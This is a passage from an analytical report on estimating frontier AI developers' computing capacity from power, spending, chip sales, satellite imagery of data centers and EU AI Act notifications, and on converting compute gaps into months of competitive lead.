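Evidence from Anthropic's data centers also favors the higher figure. Epoch AI estimates that Amazon's campus in Indiana, built for Anthropic, held about 470,000 H100e at the end of 2025. Another Amazon site, in Mississippi, held about 200,000, and Anthropic was probably its main user. If Anthropic's total had been only 770,000, those two sites would have left 100,000 H100e for all the TPUs and Nvidia chips it was renting elsewhere.

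There is no power figure for the end of 2024, so Epoch AI estimated Anthropic's compute from spending, at 209,000 H100e. Anthropic's apparent growth during 2025, nearly sixfold, therefore comes from comparing an estimate based on spending with one based on power. If both estimates were based on spending, with $1.60 an hour for 2025, growth would be about 3.7-fold. Part of Anthropic's apparent catch-up with OpenAI may come from the change of method.

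### Five American developers compared

| Developer | End of 2024, H100e (90% interval) | End of 2025, H100e (90% interval) | Main evidence for 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 384,000 (276,000–485,000) | 1.74 million (1.25–2.19 million) | Its own power disclosure |
| Google DeepMind | 420,000 (214,000–775,000) | 1.58 million (1.01–2.55 million) | Google's chips and an assumed share |
| Anthropic | 209,000 (145,000–298,000) | 1.19 million (0.84–1.72 million) | A rival's estimate of its power |
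| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 248,000 (124,000–480,000) | 1.00 million (0.61–1.64 million) | Meta's chips and an assumed share |
| SpaceXAI | 203,000 (171,000–237,000) | 635,000 (587,000–787,000) | Company statements about Colossus |

Epoch AI has revised the SpaceXAI figure slightly. Its September announcement of the dataset, *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), gave 615,000 for the end of 2025.

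The intervals for Google DeepMind and Meta Superintelligence Labs are the widest because outsiders don't know how the parent companies divide their chips. Epoch AI's interval for Google's whole stock is fairly narrow, from 4.25 to 5.85 million H100e. About 69% of that was probably running at the end of 2025, or 3.4 million H100e. Google's finance chief, Anat Ashkenazi, has said that around half of the company's machine-learning compute went to its cloud business, but the cloud half also serves DeepMind's Gemini models to business customers. Epoch AI assumes that DeepMind used 35% of the cloud half and 57% of the other half, which makes 46% overall:

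3.42 million × 0.46 ≈ 1.58 million H100e

There is little evidence for either share, and the overall figure could be between 32% and 67%. SemiAnalysis has estimated that training and research at DeepMind took 40% of all Google's compute. If cloud customers used half, only 10% would be left for running consumer versions of Gemini, search, advertising and everything else, so at least one of the two figures probably needs a different interpretation.

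Meta had about 1.7 million H100e running, but it uses many of them to choose posts and advertisements for Facebook and Instagram. Early in 2025, the company forecast that most of its capital spending that year would go to this core business. Later it spent heavily on hiring AI researchers, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised them industry-leading compute. Outside analysts estimate that Meta splits its compute about evenly between the core business and AI development. Epoch AI uses a range of 33% to 80% for the AI division's share, which it calls rough.

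SpaceXAI has the narrowest interval because SpaceX has stated how many chips it installed. Colossus 1 had 200,000 H100-generation chips and 30,000 Blackwells, and the first phase of Colossus 2 added 110,000 GB200s. The main uncertainty is whether the second phase of Colossus 2 had partly started by December 31.

The intervals are too wide to rank OpenAI and DeepMind. The intervals for OpenAI and Anthropic also overlap, but Epoch AI considers it almost certain that Anthropic was well behind, partly because OpenAI had raised about 50% more money. If the errors in the two estimates are independent, OpenAI's fleet was about 1.5 times Anthropic's, with a 90% interval from 0.9 to 2.3. The errors are probably not fully independent, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Owners* warns that overlapping intervals can exaggerate the doubt about which company has more, because an error in a shared input moves both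 estimates in the same direction. For example, both fleets contain Nvidia chips, so a mistake about how much power those chips need would partly cancel out of the ratio.

The two companies' totals also count slightly different sets of chips. Anthropic pays for the chips that Amazon and Google use to sell access to its models, and its total includes them. OpenAI's total generally excludes the equivalent chips at Microsoft. Epoch AI thinks that including or excluding such chips could change either company's estimate by 10–25%.

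### Counting data centers from above

Epoch AI also buys satellite images of large data centers and studies them alongside permits and company statements. Its analysts look for cooling units, rows of backup generators and an electrical substation, which together distinguish an AI data center from a warehouse. Images taken over time show when builders clear the land, finish the roofs and install the equipment.

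Nearly all the electricity that chips use turns into heat, so the cooling equipment gives an indication of how much power they draw. Epoch AI worked out from the specifications of hundreds of products how cooling capacity depends on features such as the number and size of the fans. It then calculates:

IT power = capacity per cooling unit × number of units / cooling overhead

The overhead accounts for heat from lighting and power supplies. At a Google building in Omaha, Nebraska, analysts counted seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across, and the model gave a cooling capacity of 210.5 MW. The cooling-water flow listed in a permit converts to almost exactly the same number. Results are usually less precise, and Epoch AI expects an estimate of IT power to be within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time.

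Misidentifying the equipment can cause far larger errors. When the analysts mistook air-cooled condensers at a Microsoft site in Wisconsin for cooling towers, the model gave an impossible 1.5 GW for one building. The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery* notes that Epoch AI has published its general method but not detailed instructions for analyzing the images, so this step would be hard for others to repeat.

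Estimating compute from power also requires knowing which chips a site uses. If no company has named them, Epoch AI assumes they are the chips the site's owner was buying about three months earlier.

The cooling method fails at Amazon's campus for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, because its buildings, like many Amazon data centers, have no large cooling units outside. Epoch AI's *Anthropic-Amazon New Carlisle* instead uses air-quality permits, which cover the diesel generators, and the state of each building in the images.

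| Date | Buildings in operation | IT power | Compute | Basis for the date |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2025 | 1–7 | 398 MW | 300,000 H100e | Roofs complete for over five months |
| December 2025 | 1–11 | 626 MW | 471,000 H100e | Roofs complete for over seven months; generators look finished |
| March 2026 | 1–16 | 910 MW | 686,000 H100e | Time that earlier buildings took from the same stage |
| October 2026 | 1–18 | 1,037 MW | 818,000 H100e | Rule of thumb |
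| March 2028 (forecast) | 1–32 | 1,925 MW | 1,746,000 H100e | Time that buildings 1–16 took |

The estimate for the first seven buildings is well supported. In October 2025, the head of Amazon's cloud business said in an interview that about 500,000 Trainium2 chips were running in Indiana. At 0.66 H100e per chip, that is 328,000 H100e, 9% more than Epoch AI's figure.

The latest increase, to 818,000, rests on weaker evidence. Epoch AI's most recent image dates from June 3, when generators and other equipment around buildings 17 and 18 were still under construction. The analysts allowed their usual five months from finished roof to operation, added four months for the unfinished work, and estimated that the buildings would start operating in October. The estimate also works out to about 1,040 H100e per megawatt for these two buildings, compared with about 750 for the older ones, so Epoch AI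 apparently assumed that they hold a newer chip than Trainium2.

The 2028 forecast projects forward from foundations that Epoch AI describes as visible in May 2026, but Epoch AI's June 3 entry describes the same land as bare. If the June entry is right, construction was less advanced than the forecast assumes, and the last 14 buildings may come later than March 2028.

Dates for data center buildings can easily be wrong by a few months. Epoch AI once forecast that New Carlisle would pass 1 GW of facility power in January 2026. Its current timeline puts that date in late March, assuming facility power is 1.2 times IT power. A two-month error would be minor in most uses of the data, but it matters here because release-based leads are only a few months long.

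Adding up the data centers in Epoch AI's database does not give a developer's total compute, because many smaller sites are missing and companies often keep secret who rents a data center and how much of it each tenant uses. As of December 3, 2026, Epoch AI estimated that the database covered 46% of the world's operating AI compute, with a 90% interval from 30% to 79%. The compute at a site known to serve one developer, such as New Carlisle, is most useful as a minimum for that developer's total.

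### Capacity and spending in late 2026

Epoch AI has made no formal forecast of OpenAI's or Anthropic's fleet for the end of 2026, so the newest evidence consists mostly of spending and contracts. OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified in court that the company planned to spend $50 billion on compute in 2026, about three times the 2025 figure. Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion in the third quarter, which is close to $40 billion a year, or about 80% of OpenAI's planned average for 2026. In 2025 Anthropic spent 42% as much as OpenAI. Epoch AI finds that Anthropic's spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold. The 80% figure is somewhat high, since OpenAI was presumably spending faster than its annual average by the third quarter.

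Anthropic has probably not caught up in chips as fast as in spending, because it has been paying much more for some of them. Rijo (2026) reported in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that the company's amended share prospectus attributes a third-quarter operating loss mainly to $5.0 billion of compute on short-term commitments. The company disclosed that such compute costs significantly more than compute under its long-term contracts.

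Another deal suggests how much more. Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month from October 2026 for 110,000 chips, which Epoch AI presumes are Blackwells equal to about 280,000 H100e. That is $4.50 per H100e-hour, nearly three times what OpenAI seems to have paid at the end of 2025. If Anthropic paid that price for its $5 billion of short-term compute and $1.60 an hour for another $5 billion, it had about 1.9 million H100e on average during the quarter. Using $1.60 for all $10 billion would give 2.8 million, almost 50% more. Spending-based estimates are now even more sensitive to the assumed price than they were in 2025.

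Forecasts of power also differ. In its April memo, OpenAI expected Anthropic to reach 3 to 4 GW by the end of 2026, while some outside forecasters expected both companies to have 5 to 6 GW. OpenAI wrote the memo before Anthropic's deal with SpaceX, which may explain some of the difference.

Converting OpenAI's power into chips will be harder than it was for 2025, when Epoch AI could treat nearly all of OpenAI's chips as Nvidia's. Broadcom has begun shipping OpenAI's own chip, according to CRN's *Broadcom Q3 Results*. Dina (2026) reported in *TensorWave OpenAI deal* that OpenAI agreed in November to take 457 MW of capacity with AMD chips over six years. Chips from different makers vary in memory and software, and Epoch AI cautions that chips with equal H100e figures may not perform equally, although converting to H100e works better for training than for other uses.

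SpaceX had about 1.4 million H100e at its two Colossus sites by mid-2026. Epoch AI estimates that about 1.1 million of these were still available to SpaceXAI after the deal with Anthropic, and the agreement with Google reduces that further. Crediting SpaceXAI with all of Colossus would therefore overstate its compute by more than a quarter.

The largest compute figures in the news are for future spending. Anthropic has committed to spend about $895.4 billion over roughly two decades, most of it on compute and infrastructure (Nolan, 2026, *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*). OpenAI gave investors a compute target of $600 billion in February and raised it to $856 billion in July (Stan, 2026, *OpenAI said $600bn for compute. July's deck says $856bn*). Neither figure shows how many chips a developer can use today, and OpenAI's target rose by more than 40% in five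 months.

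## Which compute estimates escape the release-lag problem

Every compute estimate has a date, such as the day a model came out, the quarter in which a chipmaker made a sale, or the month a data center started running. If delaying a release also moves that date, a lead calculated from it contains the same error as a release-based lead, so it can't serve as a check.

A delay before outsiders see an estimate doesn't bias the measured lead, because the estimate is dated by the underlying event. A chip sale made in March and disclosed in May is still dated to March, although nobody can use the figure until May.

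### Estimates for individual models

Estimates of a single model's training compute don't escape the release-lag problem. Epoch AI's database dates each model by its publication, announcement or release. It also gives the length of the training run for 15% of models, but has no field for the day the run ended.

Suppose a developer finishes a training run on January 1 and releases the model on July 1. The run is missing from the database for six months and then appears with a date six months too late, even if the estimate of its FLOP is accurate. If a rival finishes an equally large run on March 1 and releases the model on April 1, the database will show the rival three months ahead when it was actually two months behind.

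Longer release lags can also make growth in training compute look slower than it is. Frontier training compute grows about fivefold a year, so if every leading developer waited six months to release its models, the largest run in the database would have used less than half as much compute as the largest run anyone had finished. If lags lengthened from one month to six over the course of a year, the largest public run would grow only 2.6-fold that year, even though developers were still scaling up fivefold.

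The dates of different models can refer to different events. Epoch AI's *Inclusion* requires reliable documentation that a model exists, but not that it was released, so the database can include models that the public cannot use. Claude Mythos Preview would therefore be dated by its announcement, and the related Claude Fable 5 by its release two months later. The error can differ by two months even between models from the same company.

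Some of the compute may also be much older than the model. If a developer builds a model on an earlier one, Epoch AI counts the earlier model's pre-training in the total. DeepSeek made its reasoning model R1 by post-training DeepSeek-V3, so the total for R1 includes compute already used for V3.

An analyst who knows when a training run took place can date its compute by the run instead of the model's release. OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in February 2025 but probably finished training it around September 2024, so its compute should be dated about five months before its release. But evidence of training dates exists for few models, and it often emerges only after the release.

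The database is least complete for recent months, which matter most for measuring a current lead. In its 2025 forecast of model counts, Epoch AI acknowledged that models appear some time after their training runs and that unrevealed models are missing altogether. It thought the largest models of any period would probably become known. That assumption is reasonable for a trend covering many years but doesn't help determine who is ahead this month.

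In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) used the same data to forecast how many large models developers would release. They left out 2024 because the database ran "a handful of months" behind releases. This delay adds to the release lag. Compute figures can take even longer because, according to Epoch AI's *Database updates*, analysts sometimes add a model before calculating its compute.

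### The largest known run in 2026

Epoch AI's September 2026 summary still listed Grok 4 as the largest known training run, but a calculation on the LessWrong page *My picture of the present in AI* gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP for Anthropic's Mythos, or 2.6 times Grok 4's figure. This is weaker evidence than it seems that the database is missing a leader's largest run.

The calculation uses no information about Mythos itself. It starts from 300 MW of power, out of the 1–2 GW that each leading company had in late 2025. That much power would run about 300,000 of Amazon's Trainium2 chips or 200,000 H100s, and either group has a peak speed of about 4 × 10^20 operations per second in 8-bit arithmetic. Three months at 40% utilization gives 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP. The same calculation gives the estimate for a second model, code-named Spud. If Anthropic used half as much power or trained for half as long, the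 figure for Mythos would be half as large.

The Grok 4 estimate is also Speculative, and its 90% interval extends to about 1.6 × 10^28 FLOP, so Grok 4 could actually be the larger of the two.

Epoch AI's entry for Grok 4 may also have been out of date, because the same summary still listed New Carlisle as the largest known AI data center after SpaceX's Colossus 2 had overtaken it.

Epoch AI had no training-compute figure for Mythos, even though Anthropic had announced Mythos Preview five months earlier. Secrecy about the model's existence therefore doesn't explain the missing figure. Anthropic does not appear to have published enough detail for anyone to calculate it. Grok 4 was the largest run for which Epoch AI had a number.

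The database can therefore miss a leader's largest run, and so understate the leader's compute, because the developer held the model back or released it without describing the training.

### Estimates inferred from benchmark scores

If f is the fitted curve that relates training compute to benchmark scores, then

imputed compute = f⁻¹(benchmark score)

The only information this formula uses about a model is its score, so two models with equal scores get equal imputed compute, whatever their developers really used. Suppose the leader releases a model on March 1 and the follower releases one with the same score on August 1. The scores give a lead of five months, and so does the imputed compute, because it is calculated from the scores. If the leader had held its model for three months before release and the follower had released immediately, the true lead would be eight months, and both measures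 would be three months too short. Their agreement is therefore not evidence that the five-month lead is correct.

Imputing compute from a model's scores also hides the differences that a compute estimate is supposed to reveal. If a follower matched the leader's model with a fifth of the compute, the curve would still give both models the same figure. Epoch AI's curves produced an error of this kind for DeepSeek-V2. If a leader trained a much larger model and kept it secret, there would be no public scores from which to estimate its compute.

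Checks on release-based leads should therefore follow Epoch AI's rule for studies of benchmarks and compute, and leave out imputed estimates. The database records the estimation method, so an analyst can filter out the imputed ones.

Following the rule can exclude the most important models. When Epoch AI compared training compute inside and outside China using data from January 2025, it had no compute estimates for 11 models of particular interest, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, so its analysts imputed them from benchmark scores. The trends came from 109 models, so the imputed ones made up at most about a tenth of the data, and adding them didn't noticeably change the results. A comparison of only the best models on each side would have depended much more on the imputed models, because GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the leading American models of the time.

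Benchmark scores can also determine which models receive an estimate. Epoch AI searched for models above 10^25 FLOP for its mid-2025 list by looking for those that scored at least as high as the weakest of three models known to be over that threshold (the original GPT-4, Inflection-2 and Gemini Ultra). It also searched two leaderboards focused on Chinese models for any that beat models just under the threshold, such as Llama 3 70B. This search could miss a very large run that produced a model with disappointing scores.

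### Chips, spending and buildings

Compute estimates based on chip sales, spending and construction have their own delays, but they escape the release-lag problem because keeping a model secret doesn't change when its developer got the chips.

Sales and spending figures become public fairly quickly. Epoch AI published its estimate of Broadcom's third-quarter TPU shipments on November 4, 2026, five weeks after the quarter ended. Its estimate of Anthropic's compute spending for the same quarter followed two weeks later. Estimates of each developer's total chips take much longer. Epoch AI published its figures for the end of 2025 in September 2026, more than eight months later. Those figures can help test a lead measured at the start of 2026, but they are much less useful for testing the current one.

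An analyst who estimates compute from chip sales also has to estimate when the chips began working. Epoch AI allows between half a quarter and two quarters for this. If one developer's chips took half a quarter and its rival's took two, assuming the same delay for both would shift their relative timing by about four and a half months, which is as long as many release-based leads. But this error comes from installation and has no obvious connection to how long either company holds its models before release, so sales-based estimates and release dates are unlikely to be wrong in the same way.

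Matching spending to particular models can reintroduce the release lag. In its study of how much R&D spending goes to final training runs, Epoch AI matched each company's spending to models released one quarter later, because companies use the compute months before release. For the Chinese developer MiniMax, that meant comparing spending from October 2024 through September 2025 with the models released in 2025. The adjustment is sensible for estimating a share of a year's budget, but it would be a poor way to compare leads because it assumes that every company has the same lag.

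Construction is the only evidence that gives advance warning of new compute. Epoch AI includes planned data centers once construction starts, so its forecasts reach two or three years ahead. For example, Epoch AI's *Google Omaha* estimated 199,000 H100 equivalents at the site in September 2026 and projected 904,000 by the third quarter of 2028. Such plans can change, as when Microsoft paused construction on the second phase of its Wisconsin data center in January 2025.

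An analyst may also have good dates for a building without knowing which developer uses it. The Omaha page lists Google DeepMind as the site's user but marks this as "speculative", because Google could be using the chips for something else.

Coverage is uneven between countries, too. Most of the sites in Epoch AI's data center database are in the United States, although Epoch AI includes smaller sites abroad to improve the balance. Its analysis of construction speeds covers only American facilities. An analyst who added up known sites would probably miss more Chinese than American capacity, and so overstate the American lead in hardware.

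### New Carlisle at the end of 2025

Amazon's New Carlisle campus for Anthropic, with its 470,000 or so H100e, is a good example of how much outsiders can learn before a release. Suppose Anthropic had used the whole campus for a single 90-day run at 30% utilization, the bottom of the usual range. An H100 has a peak speed of 1.979 × 10^15 operations a second in 8-bit arithmetic, so the run would have used

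470,000 × (1.979 × 10^15) × 0.30 × 90 × 86,400 ≈ 2.2 × 10^27 FLOP

The chips are about half as fast in 16-bit arithmetic, which gives 1.1 × 10^27 FLOP. Epoch AI believes most frontier training runs use 8-bit numbers, so the higher, 8-bit figure is probably more relevant.

Even the lower figure is about twice the estimate for Grok 4. In 8-bit arithmetic, the campus could have matched Grok 4's training compute in about three weeks.

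An observer could have done a similar calculation in October 2025, when the head of Amazon's cloud business said how many chips were running in Indiana. Those chips equaled roughly 328,000 H100e, enough for 1.5 × 10^27 FLOP in 90 days. A 90-day run that started at the end of October would have finished in late January 2026, more than two months before Anthropic announced Mythos Preview. So well before any announcement, the observer could have concluded that Anthropic probably had enough chips to train a model with three times Grok 4's compute.

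The same arithmetic would have ruled out much larger runs. Anthropic would have needed about 2.2 million H100e to use 10^28 FLOP in 90 days at 30% utilization, which is nearly twice Epoch AI's central estimate of its whole fleet at the end of 2025.

The observer could not have concluded that Anthropic had carried out a large training run, in Indiana or anywhere else, because the company might have divided the chips among many experiments or used them to serve customers. Epoch AI reports that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training. That makes training a likely use of the campus, but it does not show the size of any one run. The observer also could not have judged from the chips how good a model was.

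The year-end calculation also cannot reconstruct how Anthropic trained the early version of Mythos Preview. A 90-day run on the chips in place at the end of December would have ended around March 31, but Anthropic's staff were already using that version on February 24.

Hardware data can set the earliest date a training run of known size could have ended, and the model's announcement sets the latest. New Carlisle had about 300,000 H100e in June 2025, enough to complete a run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP in 85 days at 30% utilization, so such a run could have ended as early as late September. If the developer announced the model on April 7, 2026, the possible end dates span more than six months, which is longer than most of the leads an analyst would want to check. Hardware data are therefore more useful for disproving a claim that a developer trained a huge model very early than for showing when it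 finished one.

### Notification under the EU AI Act

European law requires developers to submit notifications that could link a model and its training compute to a date before release. The European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act* says the Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its developer used more than 10^25 FLOP to train it. The Commission is reviewing that threshold. The European Commission's *Article 52* says the developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of a model meeting the threshold, or of learning that it will. The notification includes the estimated compute and how it was calculated, according to PPC Land's *Commission releases AI Act guidelines and Meta won't sign code of practice*.

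The law firm Orrick's *EU Commission* (2025) notes that the duty can arise before training is complete. PPC Land's *EU clarifies AI model thresholds in new regulatory guidelines* explains that large runs take "considerable planning", including setting aside compute in advance, so developers can tell beforehand that they will cross the threshold.

For a frontier model, the notification would date the start of training, or even the planning, rather than the end. A run of 1.3 × 10^27 FLOP spread evenly over 90 days passes 10^25 FLOP after about 17 hours. Anyone using the notification to measure a lead would still need to know how long the run lasted.

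A less compute-intensive model could cross the threshold much later, or never. The lower guess at Kimi K3's pre-training compute, 9.2 × 10^24 FLOP, is just under the threshold. If that guess is right, whether the model crossed the threshold would depend on its post-training compute.

The law may also miss models that developers never intend to release. The Act's definition of a general-purpose model, as given at artificialintelligenceact.eu, excludes models used for research, development or prototyping before they reach the market. Huxiu's legal commentary *当“未发布AI模型”进入法律视野* (2026) argues that this leaves it unclear whether the Act's duties cover a model still in internal testing. One way to reconcile the definition with early notification is to apply the duty only when a developer plans to offer the model in the EU. A developer could then keep a model for its own use without reporting it,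 and release dates would also miss that model. Huxiu adds that laws in California and Illinois focus more on the training process but still tie their main disclosure duties to deployment.

Even where the duty clearly applies, outsiders can't see the notifications. Developers submit them through a confidential system called EU SEND, according to the European Commission's *Guidelines for providers of general-purpose AI models*. Article 52 requires the Commission to publish a list of models with systemic risk, subject to the protection of trade secrets, but the Commission does not appear to have published one by early December 2026. Cornelißen (2026) reported in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission would not say in September which model versions were available in the EU. A published list might not help much, since Article 52 doesn't require it to include dates or amounts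 of compute.

The Commission's own records may also be incomplete. The duty to notify began in August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce it until August 2, 2026. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* reports that the Commission's AI Office sent developers the first formal requests on August 24. If developers comply, the Commission can compare when they started large runs without relying on release dates.

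### The estimates compared

| Estimate | Date it carries | Bias | Delay before outsiders can use it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Training compute from published details or hardware | Publication, announcement or release of the model | Includes the full release lag; secret models are missing | Usually two weeks after release for a major model to enter the database; the compute figure may come later |
| Training compute imputed from benchmarks | Publication, announcement or release of the model | Includes the full release lag and repeats the model's released capability | Until benchmark scores are public |
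| Chip sales | Quarter of sale | No release-lag bias; chips start work half a quarter to two quarters later | About five weeks after the quarter for Broadcom's TPUs |
| Compute spending | Quarter or year of spending | No release-lag bias; depends on the assumed price of compute | About seven weeks after the quarter for Anthropic |
| A developer's total chips | End of the year | No release-lag bias; includes chips that serve customers | More than eight months for the end of 2025 |
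| Data center construction | Month when a building probably starts operating | No release-lag bias; the date may be months off and the user unknown | Often none, because construction is visible in advance |
| EU notification | When a model meets the threshold, or the developer learns that it will | Little release-lag bias if the developer plans an EU release; may omit internal models | Indefinite, because notifications are confidential |

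## Turning a compute gap into months

A release-based lead is a number of months, while a compute gap is a ratio, such as ten times as many chips. An analyst can convert the ratio into months because the leader's compute has been growing, so at some earlier date the leader had only as much as the follower has now. The formula gives how long ago that was:

months of lead = 12 × ln(compute ratio) ÷ ln(annual growth factor)

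The compute ratio is the leader's compute divided by the follower's on the same date. The annual growth factor is the number by which the leader's compute multiplies each year. Dividing the natural logarithm (ln) of the compute ratio by the natural logarithm of the annual growth factor gives the number of years the leader took to grow by that ratio.

Epoch AI puts the growth of training compute for frontier language models at about fivefold a year since 2020, with a 90% interval from fourfold to sixfold. Across that range the leads, in months, are:

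| Compute ratio | Growth of 4× a year | Growth of 5× a year | Growth of 6× a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6.0 | 5.2 | 4.6 |
| 3 | 9.5 | 8.2 | 7.4 |
| 10 | 19.9 | 17.2 | 15.4 |
| 30 | 29.4 | 25.4 | 22.8 |

If training compute grows fivefold a year, a tenfold gap is a lead of about 17 months. A hundredfold gap is a lead of about 34 months, only twice as long, because the leader's compute takes as long to grow from 10 to 100 as from 1 to 10.

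### Choosing the growth rate

The growth rate depends on which models the analyst counts. Epoch AI calculated several rates from models released up to May 2024:

| Models counted | Annual growth (90% interval) | Lead for a tenfold gap |
|---|---|---|
| Ten largest models of any kind, since 2018 | 4.2× (3.6–4.9×) | 19 months |
| Ten largest language models, since mid-2020 | 5.0× (3.1–7.3×) | 17 months |
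| All notable language models, since June 2017 | 9.5× (7.4–12.2×) | 12 months |
| OpenAI's largest models | 5× (3–10×) | 17 months |
| Google DeepMind's largest models | 5× (4–6×) | 17 months |
| Meta's largest models | 7× (5–10×) | 14 months |

The right rate for measuring a lead is the fivefold one, not the 9.5-fold one. Language models started out much smaller than the largest AI systems of the time and caught up with them around 2020, so the 9.5-fold rate includes some one-off growth. The fivefold rate describes the largest language models after they had caught up, and Epoch AI's *Trends in AI* (2026) still gave that figure in November 2026. But Epoch AI says it has limited data on closed frontier models after early 2025, so the current rate is less certain.

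An industry-wide rate can also give absurd results for a single company. Grok 4's estimated training compute is about 150 times DeepSeek-V3's. At fivefold growth a year, xAI would have reached DeepSeek-V3's level 37 months before it released Grok 4, or around June 2022, but xAI was not founded until 2023. Its training compute grew far faster than fivefold a year at first, so the industry rate greatly exaggerates its lead. The rate is safer for comparing countries' frontiers, because new companies can take over from old ones without breaking the trend.

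The largest training runs give a usable growth rate, provided that the ratio also compares largest runs. An analyst might prefer to track the best models, since a lead is about capability, but their compute doesn't rise steadily. OpenAI used less training compute for GPT-5 than for GPT-4.5, an earlier and weaker model, and the formula doesn't work if the leader's compute is shrinking. Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay on whether developers with little compute can compete, suggests that Grok 3 and Grok 4 were probably inefficient for their size, so the largest run may not produce the best model.

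If the ratio compares whole fleets of chips, the growth rate should also be for whole fleets. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI's computing power grew about fourfold a year from 2023 to 2025, while the world's stock of AI compute tripled in 2025.

For OpenAI and Anthropic, an analyst can find when the leader's compute reached the follower's current level, instead of using the average growth rate. OpenAI's fleet grew from about 384,000 H100e to 1.74 million during 2025. If it grew at a constant percentage rate, it passed Anthropic's year-end figure of 1.19 million around the end of September, so OpenAI's lead in chips was about three months.

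Measured by spending, OpenAI's lead over Anthropic is much longer, at a full year. OpenAI reportedly spent $6.8 billion on cloud computing in 2024, and Anthropic reportedly spent the same amount in 2025. Part of the difference comes from falling prices, since $6.8 billion bought more compute in 2025 than in 2024. The rest arises because Anthropic's reported spending conflicts with the estimate of its power. Using spending instead of power adds nine months to the estimated lead, far more than any reasonable choice of growth rate would.

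### When growth changes or differs between the two sides

The formula needs the leader's growth rate over the period it covers, because compute growth has not been constant. According to Epoch AI, the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter grew about sixfold a year in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024.

Growth in training compute may also slow, because part of it came from longer training runs. Epoch AI found that the training time of frontier language models had grown 1.4-fold a year since 2020. Runs longer than about nine months make little economic sense, since a developer could start later with better chips and algorithms and still finish with a better model. If the trend at the time of the analysis continued, training runs would reach that limit around 2027 (90% interval 2025 to 2029). If training time then stopped growing and nothing else changed, fivefold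 annual growth in compute would fall to about 3.6-fold. Developers could make up the difference by using more chips.

Suppose the leader's compute grew 3.6-fold over the past year and fivefold per year before that. Converting a tenfold gap into months then takes two steps. The past 12 months account for a factor of 3.6, and the remaining factor of 2.8 took another 7.7 months at the older rate. The lead is just under 20 months, compared with 17 if growth had stayed at fivefold per year. The same compute ratio can therefore mean a longer lead in months because the leader's compute growth has slowed.

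Limits on chip production could slow growth further. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI and Anthropic together used 15–20% of the world's operating AI compute at the end of 2025. If their compute keeps quadrupling each year while the world's triples, they will use about 80% of the world's compute within five years. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world's. At threefold annual growth, a tenfold gap is a lead of 25 months.

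When the two sides grow at different rates, the backward-looking gap depends on the leader's growth rate and the forward-looking gap on the follower's. Epoch AI found in January 2025 that training compute for the largest language models was growing 2.9-fold a year in China and 4.8-fold elsewhere. At that pace, Chinese developers would need about two years, or 8.4-fold growth, to reach the level of developers elsewhere. Developers outside China had increased their compute by the same factor in only about 16 months, so the forward gap was eight months longer than the backward one.

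The forward gap was also more sensitive to how the analysts drew the trend lines. An alternative fit, with growth of 3.5-fold in China and 4.3-fold elsewhere, cut it from two years to about a year and a half. The backward gap implied by that fit is between 15 and 16 months, almost the same as before. Forecasts also depend on which models are included. With the ten largest models on each side, the compute ratio would widen by about two-thirds each year. With only the largest, for which growth was 3.1-fold in China and 4.2-fold elsewhere, it would widen by about a third.

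A follower can also grow faster than the leader. *Anthropic's compute spending is increasing by 4x per year* (You, 2026) puts OpenAI's growth in compute spending at 3x per year. In 2025, OpenAI spent 2.4 times as much as Anthropic. Growing at 4x per year, Anthropic would need less than eight months to reach OpenAI's 2025 level, even though OpenAI had been a year ahead.

### How errors in compute become errors in months

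The formula that converts a compute gap into months also converts an error in a compute estimate into months. Epoch AI's three confidence labels have error margins of a factor of 3, 10 and 31. If compute grows fivefold a year, errors of those sizes change the lead by about 8, 17 and 26 months.

A lead depends on two estimates. If their errors are independent, the combined margin is the square root of the sum of the squares. For two Confident estimates, that is

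√(8.2² + 8.2²) ≈ 12 months

| Labels of the two estimates | 90% margin on the lead |
|---|---|
| Confident and Confident | ±12 months |
| Confident and Likely | ±19 months |
| Likely and Likely | ±24 months |
| Confident and Speculative | ±27 months |
| Speculative and Speculative | ±36 months |

By comparison, the uncertainty in the growth rate is minor. Going from fourfold to sixfold growth changes the lead for a tenfold gap by less than five months.

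Most release-based leads are shorter than the smallest margin in the table. Epoch AI found that Chinese models had trailed American ones by seven months on average since 2023, with gaps ranging from 4 to 14 months. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) put the open-weight Kimi K3.1 Pro 93 days behind the closed frontier on December 3, 2026. The post *How far behind are open models?* gives a lag of 4–6 months on public benchmarks and 8–10 months on private ones, whose questions developers cannot see. An analyst couldn't determine which of those two ranges was right even with the best pair of training-compute estimates.

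Detecting a difference in release lags would take much better data. If the leader held its models three months longer than the follower did before release, the compute ratio would have to be accurate to within a factor of about 1.5 to show the difference. Each of the two compute estimates would have to be accurate to within a factor of about 1.3.

Estimates of whole compute fleets have much narrower intervals than estimates of individual training runs. The 90% interval for the ratio of OpenAI's fleet to Anthropic's at the end of 2025 ran from 0.9 to 2.3. At OpenAI's rate of growth that year, this puts OpenAI anywhere from one month behind to seven months ahead. That range is still as wide as the leads it would be used to check.

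### A test on o1 and DeepSeek-R1

DeepSeek's R1 came close to OpenAI's o1 on some benchmarks. Epoch AI estimates that R1 took 4 × 10^24 FLOP to train and gives a speculative figure of 4 × 10^25 for o1. For the o1 figure, Epoch AI assumes that OpenAI built the model on GPT-4o and used little compute for post-training. The o1 figure is ten times the R1 figure, so the formula gives OpenAI a lead of 17 months if training compute grows fivefold a year.

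The releases were only about four months apart. OpenAI released o1-preview in September 2024, and DeepSeek released R1 in January 2025.

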